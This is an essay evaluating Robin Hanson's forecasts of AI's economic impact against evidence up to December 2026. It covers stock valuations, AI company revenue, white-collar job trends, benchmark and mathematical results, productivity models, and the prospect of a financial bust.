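Shapira (2024) recounts in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that Hanson measured AI progress by the rate at which machines had been taking over human jobs. Extrapolating that rate, Hanson said human-level AI could take a hundred years. Shapira preferred to watch what he called optimization power, meaning how many kinds of problem AI can handle and how well. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which hadn't put many drivers out of work but could now get around the San Francisco Bay Area and were, he thought, roughly ten times safer than human drivers. LLMs showed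 the breadth of AI's abilities, since they could take almost any question in English and connect ideas from different fields.

They also disagreed about whether we can infer anything from past growth about a machine smarter than people. Hanson thinks growth comes from collecting innovations and spreading them, and that the spreading matters more. He therefore thinks it is hard for a small part of the world to grow much faster than the rest. He attributes even the human advantage over other apes largely to an ability to copy one another well. Shapira objected that copying doesn't explain where new ideas come from, and that apes who were excellent at copying physicists still wouldn't discover relativity. Besides, one part of a giant AI could pass an idea to another part in under a millisecond, so the slow spreading that holds growth back in Hanson's account would disappear.

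*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related complaint with a different example. A nuclear explosion big enough to wreck the world economy would do it in minutes, far faster than any economic transition on record, yet nobody takes that as a reason to think such a bomb impossible. The critic asked what rules determine when Hanson's extrapolation applies. Hanson has part of an answer, because his trends already include sharp breaks. The arrival of farming and of industry each sped up growth abruptly, and he expects another such break. But with only three breaks to go on, his method can't date the next one much more precisely than "the next few centuries", a range that includes the next few decades.

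Shapira's main worry was that the warning Hanson relies on would come too late. Hanson thinks people will have time to respond once the figures show AI taking jobs at a faster rate. Shapira compared this to a tiger species that starts adapting to humans only at the Industrial Revolution, when it has a few decades left and evolution needs hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson answers that preparing earlier achieves very little. In "AI Risk, Again" he pointed out that nobody in 1500 could have done much to control the weapons and organizations of the twentieth century. He would rather save the resources until there are concrete systems to work on.

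That is a fair point about preparation, but job figures still give poor warning. The obstacles inside firms that Hanson described in 2016 delay the effect on jobs, and therefore the warning. A technology could be fully able to do the work for years before any survey of occupations showed it. Shapira's measure moves early, but it has no units, so nobody can use it to estimate a date or settle a bet.

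Revenue falls between the two. It responds sooner than employment and is measured in dollars. By 2024 it also supported a different conclusion from the job reports that Hanson had studied with Scholl. Hanson had called paying customers the most direct sign that a new technology was about to cause a big change, yet in the debate with Shapira he still used jobs to estimate when human-level AI would arrive.

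## The signs he said would show a real AI revolution, checked to December 2026

Hanson still expects this boom to end like the others. In *AI is Acceleration*, an Overcoming Bias post that seems to date from February 2026, he wrote that recent events "haven't actually taught us that much more" about AI's effect on society. He argued that most of the issues people have with AI are really issues with the future, which AI might bring sooner. For example, once machines can replace almost all human labour and companies can make more of them quickly, he expects wages to fall to the cost of running a machine, well below what a person needs to live on.

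In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview online by August 2026, he said of the current burst of concern, "I actually think this is not the last one." He wants people to be able to buy insurance against robots taking their jobs, because any burst might be the last. He gave no date for human-level AI, but he said another boom in 30 years might bring machines that replace people completely. That would be much sooner than the two to four centuries he guessed in 2015. But he also expects falling populations to slow growth after about 20 years.

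Hanson's baseline forecast is that spending on software will triple, apparently over about ten years. AI companies will get 20 percent of that spending, which will make up about half of their revenue. Their software revenue would then be 0.6 times what the world spends on software today, and their total revenue about 1.2 times. The world spends a little over $1 trillion a year on software, so Hanson is forecasting AI revenue of more than $1 trillion a year, over a thousand times the amount he bet against in 2020.

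He says this would be an internet-sized effect or a bit bigger, and that the economy needs something like it just to keep doubling every 20 years. At that pace, the economy grows about 41 percent in ten years. Tripling software spending would add only about 2 percent to today's world output, so he is right that this wouldn't break the trend. Still, a boom that leaves behind a trillion-dollar industry would end very differently from the expert systems boom of the 1980s.

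His measure of success has changed too. In 2022 he wanted to know whether customers would pay for the new products. Apparently in response to a post that judged AI by its effect on the whole software industry, a reader on Overcoming Bias asked, "Why not just look at revenues from AI services?" One reason not to is that start-ups can spend investors' money on AI and get nothing useful from it. A lasting rise in software sales would be better evidence that people are benefiting, but it would take longer to appear.

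### The five signs

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Hanson described several things that should change if AI was about to transform the economy.

| Sign | Hanson's reading in 2022 | Reading by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of technology firms | Up, but less than in the dot-com boom | Comparable to the dot-com boom |
| Pay for AI specialists | Should rise; he gave no figure | Enormous for a few stars |
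| Customer revenue | Might not reach $1 billion | Tens of billions a year |
| Job automation | No change in pace or kind, 1999–2019 | Fewer office jobs, cause uncertain |
| Income going to computers | Small share, rising slowly | Still small |

Hanson reasoned that investors would bid up the price of whatever stood to profit, such as the most suitable computers and the companies that owned the software. Even a 5 percent chance that Google would be the pivotal company in the next 20 years could noticeably raise its share price. He pictured nested circles, with deep learning at the centre, then machine learning, AI, computers, technology and the whole economy. A change big enough to affect the whole economy should show up in the outer circles, and in 2022 he didn't think one had.

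By October 2025 it had. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee noted that US shares were about as expensive relative to long-run earnings as at the dot-com peak. Five companies made up close to 30 percent of the S&P 500 index, the highest share in 50 years. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public on 19 November 2026, selling about $81 billion of shares. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the company's value after the first day at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, which would make the company worth around $2.2 trillion.

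Investors may pay high prices even if they think a revolution is unlikely. If success would make a company worth $20 trillion, a 9 percent chance of success justifies a price of $1.75 trillion. High prices were also a false alarm in the late 1990s.

Pay is harder to judge. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show how much companies will pay for a few people, but not what the typical specialist earns. Hanson told Info-Tech that the gains in software may also go mainly to a few stars, because most of today's engineers probably won't be up to managing large numbers of AI agents.

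The evidence on revenue is the strongest. Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at $30.5 billion in December 2025, based on that month's sales times twelve. A year earlier it was $4.5 billion or $6.4 billion, depending on the estimate. Cotra had predicted about $17 billion for December 2025, and slightly better benchmark scores than the models achieved. Revenue exceeded her forecast while test results fell slightly short, which is the reverse of Hanson's usual warning about demonstrations.

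Cotra's median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion. Revenue also overtook the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, as its authors said in a comment published on Second Thoughts by May 2026. They admitted that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, and scored their scenario at only 17 percent on that measure. In December 2026, however, Fortune reported that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating, though sales can still rise quickly when that happens.

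Job figures from after Hanson's study with Scholl look worse for office workers. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off.

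This could be the change Hanson was looking for in the kind of job affected. But the report lists AI only as a possible cause, and the decline started in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, which was too early for many employers to have replaced anyone with it. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic are at least as likely to explain the start of the decline.

Hanson's marker for human-level AI is computers earning as much as people. The $30.5 billion going to the three AI companies is about 0.06 percent of what workers earn worldwide, and it would have to double almost eleven times to match those earnings. Pay and benefits for US employees were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The remaining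 income doesn't measure what computers earn, because it goes to the owners of every kind of property and business and to the self-employed. The employees' share has also been drifting down since about 1970.

### What the machines can do, and what the economy has done

Hanson deliberately chose five signs that don't directly measure ability, because he distrusts demonstrations. But his claim that machines are far from human level is partly about ability, and that part became much harder to defend in 2026.

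In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. ARC Prize verified the 100 percent result, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup.

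The mathematical results are more impressive because nobody had the answers beforehand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P = NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. In her forecasts for 2026, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thought AI probably wouldn't write even one paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would accept.

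Before the proofs appeared, Hanson had told Info-Tech that maths is much like software, with well-defined rules that suit current AI, and that the maths industry is so small that it "hardly matters" by comparison. He is right that maths is a much smaller industry. But a new construction that settles a famous conjecture is hard to produce without some grasp of the deep structures that he contrasted with babbling in 2017.

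The skill also extends to subjects where a computer can't check the answer. In *Robot economists' rise* (2026), the Axios journalists Neil Irwin and Courtenay Brown called AI tools "shockingly good" at much of the work economists do. They added that these abilities had far outpaced people's understanding of how to use and oversee them.

Whether all this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on the definition. A comment in the journal *Nature* argued in February 2026 that human-level intelligence is already here. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence". In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he said people confuse intelligence with autonomous pursuit of a goal, which even plants and insects manage. Real intelligence, he said, is general and well adapted to its surroundings. Hanson's standard, doing nearly everything that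 human workers do, avoids much of this dispute. Machines don't meet it yet, since people still do most of the world's paid work.

The wider economy also looks fairly normal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, close to the average annual gain since the Second World War. Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but Axios attributed the government's upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Building data centres adds to output during construction, even if the centres never earn back their cost. *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI With Arvind Narayanan*, from Capitalisn't, puts the contribution of AI investment to US growth at 1.1 percentage points in the first half of 2025. This kind of growth is good evidence of an investment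 boom, but not of AI making workers more productive.

The best explanation on Hanson's side is that production has weak links. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, modeled this in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. The simplest version assumes that a job needs fixed amounts of several tasks. If machines take over a share *s* of the work and do it *k* times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). If machines did half the work instantly, output would only double, because people would still have to do the other half.

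Software already seems to work this way. According to the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If the 180 percent means that coding became 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else sped up, the formula implies that coding was about 36 percent of the work in a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent, because the remaining work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, would take as long as before. Hanson described similar obstacles inside companies in 2016.

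But under the same formula, slow effects now don't mean slow effects later. Output rises tenfold when machines do 90 percent of the work instantly and a hundredfold at 99 percent, so most of the gains come at the end. We should expect ordinary productivity growth while important tasks still need people, whether that lasts five years or a century.

Jones takes both possibilities seriously. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that he describes a business-as-usual path much like Hanson's, in which AI keeps growth steady until the next big invention, and that he thinks most jobs, though not software engineering, include parts that are hard to automate. Yet he said of the more optimistic path, towards endless abundance, "We're kind of on that path." Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who leads research at Anthropic, goes further and warns that fully automating AI research could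 set off a growth explosion within three years, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

More evidence may not settle this soon. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that economists and AI insiders still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Hanson bases his starting belief on the record of past booms.

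### A crash without a failure

Several economists expect a crash. DeLong (2026), in *Digital Gods, Cardboard Brains, & the Coming AI Bust*, predicts a "spectacular financial" correction and says the laboratories depend on "a circular flow of GPU money and belief" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, sees four signs that the bubble has peaked: AI firms are running short of cash, a price war is building, private lenders are overexposed to software and data centres, and energy and borrowing are getting more expensive.

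In a financial bust, investors lose money because they paid too much or built too much, while in a technical failure, customers stop wanting the product because it doesn't do enough for its cost. According to EconoFact, American railway companies borrowed heavily in the nineteenth century to build new lines. When investors no longer wanted all the companies' bonds, many of the companies went bankrupt, which brought down one of New York's biggest banks and set off the panic of 1873. The country kept its railways, and the internet also survived the dot-com crash, but expert systems failed as a product.

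Storm predicts both kinds of bust. He expects disappointing productivity gains even if the financial trouble passes, and INET's *Russell's Teapot* argues on technical grounds that building ever larger language models has "reached a dead end". He made these arguments in the spring of 2026. The autumn's proofs count heavily against the technical argument, but they don't show that size alone was enough, because companies now improve models in other ways too.

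The financial danger is easier to believe. According to The Spectator Australia, Morgan Stanley expected AI companies to sell $570 billion of bonds in 2026, and the companies must pay interest on them whatever their revenue. Competitors keep undercutting one another's prices, and the latest chips age quickly. If lenders lost confidence, construction could stop suddenly, along with the growth it produced. Many of today's chips would soon be out of date, whereas railway track lasted for decades. But trained models cost very little to store and copy, so they would survive their makers' bankruptcy.

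Hanson's latest forecast also combines a financial bust with technical success. He told Info-Tech that good Chinese models, which anyone can download, may push prices down to the cost of running them. In that case "these big initial players will be losers", and people who invested in Anthropic or OpenAI will lose their money while everyone else gets cheap AI. Anthropic's shareholders disagree so far. If he is right, a crash wouldn't show that the technology had failed. His favourite measure, AI revenue, could also mislead, because it can fall in a price war while people use AI more than ever. After a crash, it would therefore be important to measure how much work customers still use AI for, as well as how much they pay.
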